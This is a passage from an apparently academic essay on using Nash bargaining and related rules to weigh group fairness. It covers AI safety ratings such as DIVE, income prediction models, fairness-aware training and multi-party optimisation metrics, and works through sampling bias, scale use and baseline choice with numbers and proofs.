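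Even in the most cohesive DIVE group, agreement was only 0.33. A high index shows that a group is distinct, but its members may still disagree about most images. Some categories are also broad, such as "East Asian", which included people whom the recruitment platform listed as Middle Eastern.

### Minorities inside a group

Each group's score is an average of its raters' scores, so the Nash product doesn't protect a minority within a group. Suppose all 100 raters in a group give model P a score of 0.60, while 80 of them give model Q 0.74 and the other 20 give it 0.05. Q's group score is 0.602, so if every other group scores the two models equally, the product ranks Q above P. Those 20 raters are as badly served as any group the product was meant to protect, but their scores don't enter the product as a separate factor.

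Using the geometric mean within the group as well would lower Q's score to 0.43 and put P ahead. This treats individuals as the parties, as Nash did. But one person who rated every image completely harmful would reduce the whole product to zero. The evaluator would also need a reliable score for every person, but each DIVE rater saw only a twentieth of the images.

### Is a rating a utility?

Nash's utilities come from choices between gambles. Suppose someone rates three images 0, 2 and 4 for harm. If these ratings measured utility, that person would be as willing to see the middle image as to toss a coin between the other two. Rating forms don't include such choices, and the step from 0 to 1 may not matter as much as the step from 3 to 4.

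Researchers have to choose how to turn verbal ratings into numbers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses on gender-related topics. For one of their training methods, they converted the five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" into 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, rather than the evenly spaced 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

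The numbers assigned to each answer can change which response ranks higher. Suppose everyone in a group chooses "agree" when asked whether one response is helpful, while for another response 55% choose "strongly agree" and 45% choose "neutral". If the answers are scored in equal steps, the second response scores higher, at 0.775 to 0.75. With the numbers that Ali and colleagues used, the first scores higher, at 0.8 to 0.775. No rule for combining groups' scores can correct this, because the change happens within a single group's score.

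A single rating may also cover only part of what matters to someone. In this study, 21% of the responses that participants rated as emotionally aware were also rated as toxic. An evaluator who wants one utility per person has to decide how much weight to give each quality.

### Stretching, shifting and uneven use

Even if ratings are good measures within a group, different groups may use the scale differently. Multiplying the groups' ratings protects against one kind of difference, where all of one group's ratings are scaled by a constant factor. The table shows which of the earlier models X, Y and Z would win if one group used the scale differently but no opinions changed.

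| Scale use | Average | Nash product | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | X | Y | Z |
| A halves every score | Y | Y | X |
| B adds 0.25 to every score | X | X | Y |
| B's scores above 0.50 rise a quarter as fast | X | X | Z |
| A gives nothing above 0.80 | Y | Y | Z |

Halving A's scores halves every product and leaves Y ahead of X. But if B's raters are more generous by one point on a five-point scale, their scores rise by 0.25 and X overtakes Y, by 0.665 to 0.664. Group B still prefers Y by the same amount, but its more generous scores make it look better served, so its preference counts for less.

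Adding a constant to one group's scores can change the ranking by Nash product but not the ranking by average, because it raises every model's average equally. An evaluator therefore has a reason to use the Nash product if they mainly suspect that groups stretch the scale, and the average if they mainly suspect that groups shift it.

Differences in how groups use the rating scale can change the result under either rule. If B's raters are reluctant to use the top half of the scale, their scores of 0.58 for X and 0.62 for Y become 0.52 and 0.53, and the product rule switches from Y to X. If A's raters never go above 0.80, their preference for X over Y disappears from the scores, and the average switches to Y.

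An evaluator could cancel a shift by having every group rate the same baseline system and multiplying gains over it, since the shift affects both ratings equally. The baseline then serves as the disagreement point, and the evaluator has to justify choosing it. DIVE included some common images, such as a photograph of a dog, as attention checks that raters were supposed to mark "not at all harmful". These help fix the harmless end of the scale. But the product in the DIVE example measures gains from the harmful end, so the evaluator would need images that every group considers completely harmful.

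### Scale use or real disagreement?

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, studied how groups in DIVE used its rating scale. They cite research showing that people's ratings differ by more than a stretch and a shift of the scale, so they model each rater's perception of severity with a separate increasing function. If nothing more is known about those functions, only the order of each group's scores can be used, and Arrow's theorem applies.

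The method compares a group's ratings with labels from trained raters who follow written safety guidelines. For each rating from 0 to 4, it calculates the share of images with that rating that the trained raters called unsafe. This share should rise with the rating. For East Asian raters, it didn't rise consistently between 1 and 3, so a higher rating in that range didn't reliably mean a more serious violation of the guidelines.

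Raters were scored from 0 to 1 on how well they ordered degrees of harm and how well they separated unsafe images from safe ones. On sexual images, White raters scored 0.45 for ordering and Latinx raters 0.34, but their separation scores were much closer, at 0.64 and 0.62. Groups can therefore roughly agree about which images are harmful but use the middle of the rating scale differently.

Low scores on these measures don't prove that a group is using the scale badly. When Mishra and colleagues replaced the trained raters' labels with the judgments of all the other groups, the narrow groups of Black raters scored lowest on both measures. The researchers suggest that a crowd's judgment may not reflect how historically marginalised groups see harm, and they warn against using the measures to exclude a group.

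In DIVE, at least part of the gap between Black and White raters depends on what the question asks. Black raters' mean was 0.43 points higher than White raters' for harm to themselves, but only 0.20 points higher for harm to others. If Black raters simply added a constant to every answer, the two gaps would be equal. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) also supports the idea that groups apply different standards. It inferred rules from each group's ratings and found that rules unique to one group tended to apply where that group's ratings differed from others'.

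### Training on one group's ratings

The US–German study also trained models on different groups' ratings. Its best-known result is that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, so if half of women's ratings called a response toxic, about 45% of comparable men's ratings would.

Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven small open models separately on ratings from contrasting demographic groups, using equal numbers of ratings from each group in a pair. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the higher-rated of two responses. GPT-4o-mini then scored the fine-tuned models' responses. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants'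 ratings.

The method uses only which response got the higher rating, so stretching or shifting a whole group's scores shouldn't affect it. The results suggest that the groups also order responses differently, although chance may explain part of the gap because participants rated different random samples. They don't show which model serves a group better, because one language model judged all the finished models and the groups didn't rate them.

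The team also compared ways to combine conflicting ratings of the same response. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158 and using only unanimous ratings by 0.039. Requiring unanimity left fewer examples to learn from, which probably explains some of its poor result. Averaging reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating, so at this stage it seems to lose much less than majority voting.

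### How small samples affect the rules

DIVE has about 21 usable raters in each of its 30 groups, and each group gave about one rating per image. Other datasets have even smaller groups. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), the chatbot dataset PRISM has 1,303 raters, of whom 12 are Middle Eastern and 8 are Indigenous or Pacific Islanders.

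Let μ be the score that a whole population would give, and σ the standard deviation of its members' ratings. A sample of n people gives μ + e, where the error e averages zero and e² averages σ²/n. For small errors,

log(μ + e) ≈ log μ + e/μ − e²/(2μ²).

The middle term averages to zero, but the last one is always negative, so the log of the estimated score is too low by about σ²/(2nμ²) on average. Its standard deviation is about σ/(μ√n). If 60% of a group approve of a model, σ is 0.49.

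| | 10 raters | 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the score | 0.155 | 0.0155 |
| Bias in the log of the score | −0.033 | −0.0003 |
| Standard deviation of the log | 0.26 | 0.026 |

Random error is a much bigger problem than bias here. Suppose the scores of X and Y are approval rates, and each group provides 10 new raters for each model. The product then puts Y ahead of X only slightly more than half the time, compared with about 96% of the time with 1,000 raters. Even with 1,000, the average puts X ahead only about 78% of the time, because the models' true averages differ by 0.01.

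The product becomes less reliable as scores fall. At 20% approval with 10 raters, the score has a standard deviation of 0.13, but its log has a standard deviation of 0.63. The worst-served group therefore adds the most noise to the product, whereas it adds slightly less noise to the average than a group at 60% does. There is also an 11% chance that none of the 10 raters approves, which makes the product zero.

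*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) proves that weighting the groups can make the Nash product even harder to estimate from a sample. Suppose one group scores 1 and a second group, weighted by an exponent of 0.05, has an approval rate of 0.1%. The true weighted product is 0.71, but a sample of 100 people from the second group has a 90% chance of containing no approvals, which makes the estimate zero. No fixed sample size is large enough to give an accurate estimate in every such case.

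Other power means can be easier to estimate than the Nash product, which corresponds to an exponent of zero. In simulated games, *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) found that estimates were good for exponents above 1, fairly good below −1, and difficult near zero. With two groups, a change in one group's score changes the harmonic mean by at most twice as much, but the geometric mean has no such limit.

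The worst-case rule has a different problem. If 30 groups all have a true approval rate of 60%, the rule picks out whichever group had the lowest approval rate in its sample by chance.

| Raters per group | Expected average | Expected geometric mean | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

With 10 raters per group, the lowest score makes the system appear to fail one group badly, even though it serves every group equally well. With only five groups, the expected lowest score would be 0.42. Dividing raters into smaller groups to find neglected people therefore makes the worst-case rule more likely to identify a group as neglected when none is.

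### Reducing the noise

The simplest remedy is to recruit more raters, but halving the random error takes four times as many. DIVE paid its 637 raters $22.50 each, about $14,000 in total. At that rate, 1,000 raters in each of the 30 groups would cost $675,000. Adding counts to small samples, as Polis does, prevents zeros without more raters but reduces a small group's influence.

An evaluator can also correct the bias. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of the gaps between groups exaggerate them when samples are small, and that resampling the same data doesn't solve the problem. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) corrects one such summary, the variance of the groups' scores, by subtracting the average sampling variance. For the 30 equal groups with 10 raters each, the correction is 0.024, which is all of the expected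 variance. For the product, an evaluator could add σ²/(2nμ²) back to the log of each group's score, using estimates of σ and μ. This doesn't remove the random error and can't correct a score of zero.

Dropping small groups removes their noise but also excludes the people the evaluator wanted to protect. For the worst-case rule, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) recommends averaging the three lowest groups. In its image-classification tests with many groups, choosing models this way almost always gave fairer results. However, the average can partly hide one very badly served group.

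*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates all the groups' scores together and gets reliable results even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. But borrowing information from related groups risks smoothing away whatever is peculiar to one of them. In DIVE, the association index was 1.04 for Gen Z raters and 1.12 for Black raters, but 1.38 for Black Gen Z raters. An evaluator who assumed that age and ethnicity had separate effects would probably miss much of that difference.

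Language models could replace human raters at very low cost. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate how safe prompts were, giving a demographic description with each. The scores were consistent and varied little with the description. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness, but the models may have ignored the descriptions, and the study collected no human ratings to check against. The DIVE team compared a small Gemma model's ratings with human ones. Telling the model which group to represent raised its rank correlation with that group's ratings from 0.02 to 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match. Larger models may do better, but replacing human raters with a model this inaccurate would replace sampling error with an error that more samples can't reduce.

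## Group fairness in prediction as a bargaining problem

We can check a model's income predictions against what people actually earn, so its score for a group doesn't depend on how the group's members use a rating scale. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each group's errors. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) treats the groups that share a prediction model as bargainers and recommends the rule that *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposed as an alternative to the Nash product.

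### Groups as players

A predictor is a formula that turns facts about a person, such as age, into a prediction. Its risk for a group is its average error for the group's members, often the average squared error. Han and colleagues translate the parts of a bargaining problem as follows.

- Each group is a player, and its utility is its risk with a minus sign.
- The disagreement point is the risk of a baseline predictor, such as one that predicts the average income for everyone.
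- A group's ideal point is the lowest risk that any available predictor achieves for that group.
- The feasible set contains every combination of group risks that some available predictor produces.

A group's gain is the baseline's risk minus the chosen predictor's risk. Its relative improvement is this gain as a share of the largest gain it could have:

ρ = (baseline risk − risk) / (baseline risk − lowest possible risk).

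A group's share is 1 if it does as well as it would with a predictor built for it alone, and negative if it does worse than under the baseline. Han and colleagues choose the predictor that makes the smallest share as large as possible, and show that several older fairness methods correspond to other bargaining solutions.

A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose a model predicts income by multiplying a person's age, measured from the average, by a single slope b. The best slope is 1 for group 1 and 3 for group 2, and the baseline ignores age. If ages vary equally in both groups, then in suitable units the gains are 1 − (b − 1)² for group 1 and 9 − (b − 3)² for group 2, with maximums of 1 and 9. The table covers the case where the error no slope can remove is the same in both groups.

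| Aim | Bargaining solution | Slope | Group 1's share | Group 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst risk (group DRO) | Worst-case rule for risks | 2 | 0% | 89% |
| Smallest worst shortfall from a group's ideal (minimax regret) | Equal loss | 2 | 0% | 89% |
| Largest minimum gain (maximin explained variance) | Worst-case rule for gains | 1 | 100% | 56% |
| Largest product of gains | Nash | 1.27 | 93% | 67% |
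| Largest minimum share (relative improvement) | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1.5 | 75% | 75% |

Group 2 has nine times as much to gain, so minimising the worst shortfall leaves group 1 with no improvement. Maximising the minimum gain ignores group 2 instead, because group 1's gain is always the smaller one and the rule therefore picks the slope that is best for group 1. Changing the units of one group's errors would not change the slope chosen by either the Nash product or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but the Nash product gives group 1 a larger share of its possible gain than it gives group 2.

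### Equal shares and individual monotonicity

In Nash's example of Bill and Jack, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each man 62% of the most he could gain, so Bill gains 11.2 and Jack gains 5.3. Forbidding deals that give Jack more than 5 does not change the Nash solution, but it changes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because it lowers Jack's maximum. Bill then gains 14.1 and Jack gains 3.9, each 78% of his maximum.

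Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as adding a fourth model to X, Y and Z showed. They replaced that condition with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up worse off when the options grow in its favour and the other party's best possible outcome stays the same. For two parties, their rule is the only one that satisfies individual monotonicity, Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance.

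*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives a short proof. It first rescales the utilities so that disagreement is (0, 0) and each party's best outcome is 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule then picks some point (k, k). The smaller feasible set made up of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (k, k) and all lotteries between them is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require (k, k) as its solution. The full set contains the smaller one and has the same best outcomes, so by monotonicity each party must get at least k. No point in the full set gives either party more than k without giving the other less, so the solution is (k, k).

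The Nash product violates individual monotonicity. Suppose the feasible set consists of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and the lotteries between them. The largest product is at (0.75, 0.75). Now suppose (1, 0.7) replaces (0.75, 0.75). The old point is still feasible, because a lottery between (0, 1) and (1, 0.7) can give (0.75, 0.775). Whatever the first party gets, the second can now get at least as much as before, and the first party's best outcome is still 1. But the largest product is now at (1, 0.7), so the second party drops from 0.75 to 0.70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (0.77, 0.77), so both parties gain.

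Developers have more predictors to choose from when they add a feature or use a more flexible type of model. Han and colleagues object that under the Nash product this can harm a group. They write that individual monotonicity guarantees that no group loses from a richer class of models, but that holds only if the other groups' best possible results stay the same, and a richer class will usually improve those too.

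The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can harm a group when new options raise another group's maximum. Suppose two groups can each gain 1 at the same time, so both rules pick (1, 1). A new type of model then makes (2, 0) possible, along with mixtures of the two. The Nash product still picks (1, 1). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks (1.33, 0.67) because the first group's maximum has doubled, so the second group loses a third of its gain. To rule out every such loss, an evaluator needs a rule with strong monotonicity, which means that no party loses when the options grow. Kıbrıs shows that the worst-case rule for gains has this property, but that rule isn't scale-invariant.

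### Averaging predictors instead of drawing lots

These results assume a convex feasible set, which Nash obtained from lotteries. A bank could choose between two predictors by tossing a coin, but Han and colleagues prove that it often has no reason to. Suppose one predictor predicts 4 and another predicts 8 for a person whose true value is 5. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, so a coin toss between them has an expected squared error of 5. Averaging the two predictions gives 6, which has a squared error of 1.

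Squared error is convex, so averaging two predictions never gives a higher expected error than choosing one by coin toss. This holds for every person and therefore for every group. The set of achievable group risks may not be convex, but making it convex by randomizing between predictors adds no Pareto-optimal points. Any bargaining solution that picks a Pareto-optimal point of the enlarged set therefore picks one that a predictor that doesn't randomize can achieve.

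The theorem requires a continuous, convex measure of error and a compact class of predictors that also contains the averages of its predictors, or of their parameters. Linear and logistic regression can meet these conditions. Neural networks of a fixed design generally don't, because averaging two networks' parameters can produce a bad network. Han and colleagues leave open the problem of models with more parameters than the data can determine.

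An evaluator choosing between finished chatbots can't average them, and on a short list even the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can violate individual monotonicity. Suppose three models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.90) for two groups. The rule compares each group's score with the best score that group gets from any model, and picks the model whose smaller share is largest. That is the third model, with a smaller share of 0.75. If a developer adds a model that scores (0.80, 0.80), the rule switches to it. The second group's score falls from 0.90 to 0.80, although neither group's best score has changed.

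### Three or more groups

*An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* (Roth, 1979) proved that with three or more parties no rule satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and monotonicity, even if monotonicity applies only when everyone's best possible outcome stays the same.

The proof uses an example in which three parties can choose gains of (0, 1, 1), gains of (1, 0, 1), no deal (0, 0, 0), or any lottery among these. Every Pareto-optimal outcome gives party 3 a gain of 1. Suppose the options then expand to include every combination in which nobody gets more than 1 and the total is at most 2. The three parties are now in identical positions, so symmetry and Pareto optimality give each of them 2/3. Party 3's gain falls from 1 to 2/3, although the options only grew and each party's best possible gain is still 1.

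Insisting on equal shares also wastes gains. In the smaller set, the only outcome that gives all three parties the same share is (0, 0, 0), so the original Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would pick no deal, as Roth points out. Maximising the smallest share gives (0.5, 0.5, 1) instead. Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar (2015) proved in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* that the conflict between the axioms remains even without symmetry, when a rule may treat the parties unequally.

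In *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, Imai (1983) repaired the rule by breaking ties. The new rule, leximin, maximises the smallest share, then the second smallest among the options that tie, and so on. For example, it prefers shares of (0.6, 0.8, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.7, 0.9). Imai proved that leximin is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and weaker versions of independence and monotonicity.

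Independence now applies only if removing options leaves everyone's best outcome unchanged. Monotonicity protects a party only if the combinations available to all the others stay the same. In Roth's example, the most that parties 1 and 2 can have between them rises from 1 to 2 when the options grow, so this version doesn't protect party 3. With 30 groups of raters, as in DIVE, it would protect a group only if a new model left the joint options of the other 29 unchanged. The Nash product has the same axioms for any number of parties, so its advantage over the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule grows when an evaluator has many groups.

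### North Dakota and 400 comparisons

Han and colleagues tested their rule by predicting the logarithm of full-time workers' incomes in the 2018 American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau. In North Dakota, with age as the only feature, predictions could improve about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers.

| Rule | White workers' share | Non-white workers' share |
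|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | −74% | 82% |
| Relative improvement | 57% | 57% |

If the most that white workers could gain is 1 unit, the most that non-white workers could gain is about 10. Minimax regret makes the groups' shortfalls almost equal, leaving white workers 1.74 units short of their ideal and non-white workers about 1.8. But white workers then have larger errors than if the predictor had ignored age. Relative improvement can't leave a group worse off than the baseline if the baseline is one of the available predictors, because choosing the baseline would give every group zero percent of its possible gain. The Nash product also excludes any predictor that leaves a group below the baseline.

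Compared with minimax regret, equal shares leave each white worker about 1.3 units better off and each non-white worker about 2.5 units worse off. Han and colleagues justify equal shares by scale invariance, but both groups' errors are already in the same units, so their case depends on the moral claim that each group is owed the same fraction of what is possible for it.

That claim is plausible if the limits on prediction are nobody's fault, but less so if developers caused them. Suppose a baseline speech recogniser gets 40% of words wrong for two groups. The best available system gets 10% wrong for one group but 34% for the other, because developers collected few recordings of its speakers. Giving each group half of its possible improvement leaves error rates of 25% and 37%. This counts as equal treatment by that measure, even though past neglect of the second group reduces the improvement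 it can claim now.

The full test covered 50 states, two ways of dividing workers (by sex and by race) and four features used one at a time, which makes 400 configurations. The ratio of one group's possible improvement to the other's ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80. It was between 0.8 and 1.25 in 27% of configurations, and one group had more than twice as much to gain as the other in 26%. The imbalance was greatest for workers divided by race when the only feature was whether a person was the head of the household. In that case, one group had more than twice as much to gain in 86% of states.

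These figures show how often groups differ in what they can gain, not how often a rule harms one of them. The researchers chose three states with large imbalances to compare the rules in detail. In Hawaii, with age as the feature, minimax regret gave non-white workers 24% of their possible improvement and white workers 78%. Using all four features changed the ratio for race from 3.48 to 1.71 in Hawaii and from 0.10 to 0.32 in North Dakota. Real income models use many features, so their imbalances may be smaller than most of the 400.

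Some of the imbalance may also come from the baseline, which predicts the overall average income for everyone. Each group's ideal predictor has its own average as well as its own slope. If a group earns less than the overall average, correcting the average therefore counts as possible improvement, even if age doesn't help predict income in that group. A small group's average is especially likely to be far from the overall average, which mostly reflects the large group.

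Shares are also hard to estimate for a group with little to gain, because the group's possible improvement is the denominator. In Han and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee, the error bound is inversely proportional to the smallest of the groups' possible improvements.

### Who sets the baseline

Changing the baseline can make any of the earlier models X, Y and Z win. Their scores from groups A and B are (0.95, 0.45), (0.80, 0.58) and (0.62, 0.62). The table gives the Nash products of their gains.

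| Baseline for A and B | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.428 | **0.464** | 0.384 |
| (0.75, 0.30) | **0.030** | 0.014 | A is below baseline |
| (0, 0.55) | B is below baseline | 0.024 | **0.043** |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the same three winners if each group's ideal is its best score on the list, so changing the rule doesn't make the choice of baseline less important. Han and colleagues accept this, and say that a new baseline defines a new bargaining problem. The baseline plays the same role as the reference state in Kaneko and Nakamura's welfare ranking.

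A previous model is one candidate for the disagreement point, because the groups would keep it if they could veto a release. But this choice preserves old advantages. If the previous model scored (0.75, 0.30), X has the highest Nash product, and X is the best model for the group that was already better served. Han and colleagues advise against a baseline that is already a compromise between groups, because a group that is happy with the compromise has no reason to bargain. Han and colleagues would accept an existing model that uses fewer features, if it has a clear interpretation.

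Another candidate for the disagreement point is having no model at all. In a bargaining problem, as Kıbrıs notes, each party can bring about disagreement alone. Chatbot users can do this by leaving, but people can't stop a bank from predicting their income. The groups may also have different alternatives to the chatbot. If group A's users have a rival product worth 0.75 to them and group B's have nothing, the Nash product is 0.090 for X and 0.029 for Y, so the group with the better alternative gets its favourite model. This is normal in bargaining. Rachmilevitch (2010), in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, derives that solution partly from the condition that a better fallback raises a party's payoff. In a public service, this effect would reward people for already having an alternative.

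Chance level is the expected score from guessing. On a test with two equally likely answers, it is 0.5 for both groups, which rules out X and puts Y ahead of Z, 0.024 to 0.014. Chance level doesn't depend on earlier models or rival products, so it is hard to manipulate. But it exists only for tasks with known answers, and a group's score from guessing has little to do with what the group deserves.

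A baseline can also express a right to a minimum level of service. The baseline (0, 0.55) guarantees group B a score of 0.55 and makes Z win. It excludes X, but it also makes B's small gains above 0.55 count for a great deal. An evaluator can think B has a right to 0.55 without thinking that a score of 0.55 is worth nothing to B. If the evaluator uses 0.55 only as a minimum and still multiplies scores from zero, X is excluded but Y wins.

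Rights can also conflict. If group A is entitled to 0.65 and group B to 0.60, none of the three models satisfies both rights, and the Nash product can't be used to choose between them. The developer then has to build a better model or decide which group's right to relax. Evaluators should fix whichever baseline they prefer before anyone sees the scores, since a developer who knows the scores can pick the baseline that makes a favoured model win.

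### Bargaining over each training step

*Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies the Nash product to the steps of training instead of the finished model. The method uses a small validation set of people from every group to adjust how much each training example counts. For each group, it calculates the gradient, which gives the direction of adjustment that lowers the group's error fastest. The group's utility from a step is how far the step goes in that direction, multiplied by how steeply the error falls. The disagreement point is no adjustment, which gives every group zero utility.

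Suppose there are only two numbers to adjust. Group A's error falls fastest in the direction (1, 0), and group B's in the direction (−8, 6). Adding these gives (−7, 6), which raises A's error. Maximizing the Nash product gives the direction (1, 3), which lowers both groups' errors. B's gradient is ten times as long as A's, but the extra length doesn't affect this direction because the Nash solution is scale invariant.

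Such conflicts were common in the existing methods Zeng and colleagues examined. In most passes through the data, fewer than 3% of the steps suited every group. They therefore used Nash bargaining for the first 15 of 50 passes, then switched to one of three established goals: low average error across groups, a small gap between groups, or low error for the worst-served group.

They tested this on six datasets, measuring accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Three of the results follow, each without and with the bargaining stage.

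| Dataset and later goal | Overall AUC | Largest gap between groups | Lowest group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, small gap | 0.706 → 0.779 | 0.039 → 0.029 | 0.686 → 0.764 |
| Credit default, worst group | 0.682 → 0.661 | 0.016 → 0.022 | 0.674 → 0.650 |
| Communities and crime, average | 0.679 → 0.700 | 0.071 → 0.129 | 0.643 → 0.636 |

Bargaining helped in most of the comparisons, but it sometimes made accuracy or fairness worse on the credit default dataset and the communities and crime dataset. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to uninformative validation data in both cases. Some of the test sets were also small. The student performance test set had about 65 students, so differences of one or two hundredths there mean little.

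In simulations, bargaining throughout training usually led to Pareto-optimal models but didn't always make the groups' errors equal. Bargaining stops once no step can help every group, and where it stops depends on where training began, so the method needs a separate fairness goal afterwards.

A developer can skip a step, so "no adjustment" seems a more natural disagreement point than any of the baselines for finished models. But if no step helps every group, the algorithm still takes one toward the later fairness goal, which may increase some group's error. The resulting model becomes the disagreement point for the next step, so any group whose error rose bargains from a worse position than before.

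## A Nash-product metric for multi-party optimisation

In the income example, each group had one measure of success, prediction accuracy. In multi-party optimisation, each party has several aims, and an algorithm searches for solutions that suit everyone. For example, a regulator planning drone routes wants safety and compliance, while a delivery company wants low costs and flexibility. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Xu and Luo, 2026) replaces the usual averaged score for such algorithms with a Nash product. The paper cites Nash's bargaining theory but uses its own axioms, which leave out scale invariance.

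### Scoring a set of solutions

The algorithm returns a set of solutions, perhaps a hundred routes, for people to choose from. A route is Pareto optimal for the company if no other route is better on one of the company's aims and at least as good on the rest. The results of all the Pareto optimal routes, from the cheapest to the most flexible, make up the company's front, which differs from the regulator's.

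Researchers usually score the set separately for each party, with one of two metrics, and then average over the parties.

- Inverted generational distance (IGD) is the average distance from each point on the party's front to the nearest solution in the set. Lower is better.
- Hypervolume is the volume of possible results that the set improves on, measured from a reference point that stands for a poor result. Higher is better.

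The ideal is a solution that is Pareto optimal for every party, but *Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization as Consensus Search* (2026) notes that one may not exist. *Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms for Multi-party Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes such solutions as inherently acceptable to everyone. That seems too strong, because the cheapest route is Pareto optimal for the company even if it is so inflexible that the company would never choose it.

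### Two cases on a map

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with averaging through an example in which two parties choose points on a map. Each party wants to be close to two targets, so its Pareto-optimal points form the straight line between the targets.

In Case 1, party A's targets are (1, 1) and (3, 3), and party B's are (3, 1) and (5, 3). The lines joining each party's targets are parallel and 1.41 apart, so no point is Pareto optimal for both parties. One set of solutions lies along A's line, and another lies between the lines. Suppose a party's loss is the distance from its line to the solutions. The set on A's line then has a loss of 0 for A and 1.41 for B, and a set halfway between the lines has a loss of 0.71 for each. Both sets average 0.71, although B bears the whole loss in the first.

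In Case 2, A's targets are (1, 1) and (5, 3), and B's are (2, 3) and (4, 1). The line joining A's targets crosses the line joining B's at (3, 2), the only point that is Pareto optimal for both. One set clusters around the crossing and the other spreads along B's line. The table shows the IGD for an extreme version, in which the first set contains only the crossing point and the second covers B's whole line.

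| Set | A's IGD | B's IGD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing point only | 1.58 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| All of B's line | 1.21 | 0 | 0.60 |

The set on B's line has a lower IGD for both parties, so multiplying the two values wouldn't favour the crossing point either. A set scores well on IGD by covering a party's whole front, even though the parties will have to agree on a single solution. For the same reason, a set with half its points on A's line and half on B's would score very well in Case 1 without containing any compromise.

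### From losses to a product

IGD is a loss, so Zhao and colleagues subtract it from a constant C to get a positive utility, then multiply:

score = (C − L_1) × (C − L_2) × … × (C − L_M),

where L_m is party m's loss. To choose C, they run NSGA-II, a standard algorithm, ten times, take the largest loss of any party and add a small margin. Zero utility therefore means a result slightly worse than the worst one in those trial runs.

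C is the zero point from which the product measures gains, so changing it can change how sets rank, although they write that it only keeps the utilities positive and doesn't affect comparisons between sets. One of their test problems is a larger version of Case 1, with lines 20 apart. Again taking distance as the loss, a set on party 1's line has losses of 0 and 20. With C = 25, the product ranks a balanced set above this one if each party's loss is below 13.8. With C = 500, each loss has to be below 10.1. The average requires losses below 10, so at C = 500 the product favours balance almost no more than the average does.

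### Concessions and the penalty

Because a product of losses doesn't show whether a set contains a compromise, Zhao and colleagues add a penalty based on how much a party would have to concede to accept each solution. They compare the solution with each of the party's Pareto-optimal solutions, find the aim on which it falls furthest behind, and express the shortfall as a share of that aim's full range. The smallest shortfall over all those comparisons is the solution's deviation. Dividing it by the largest deviation among the other parties' Pareto-optimal solutions gives the concession rate. A rate of 0 means the solution is Pareto optimal for the party, and a rate of 1 means it is as bad for the party as the worst of the other parties' Pareto-optimal solutions.

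In the problem with lines 20 apart, each line is 40 long. A point halfway between the middles of the two lines has a concession rate of 0.19 for both parties, and a point halfway between their ends has a rate of 0.45. If each party accepts a rate of up to 0.3, about three-quarters of the line halfway between them is acceptable to both. If neither party accepts any concession, no point is acceptable to both.

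Any excess over a party's threshold counts as a violation. The method adds up the violations of all solutions in the set, multiplies the total by a penalty rate and adds the result to the party's loss. The penalty rate is high enough that any other party's favourite that exceeds the threshold has a penalised loss at least as high as the worst loss among those favourites.

Large penalties can make utilities negative, and two negative utilities have a positive product. With C = 10 and penalised losses of 12 and 13, the utilities are −2 and −3, so the score is 6, and larger penalties would raise it. Zhao and colleagues report scores of zero where no mutually acceptable region exists, which suggests that they replace negative utilities with zero. All such sets would then tie, even if one is better for every party.

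### What changed the rankings

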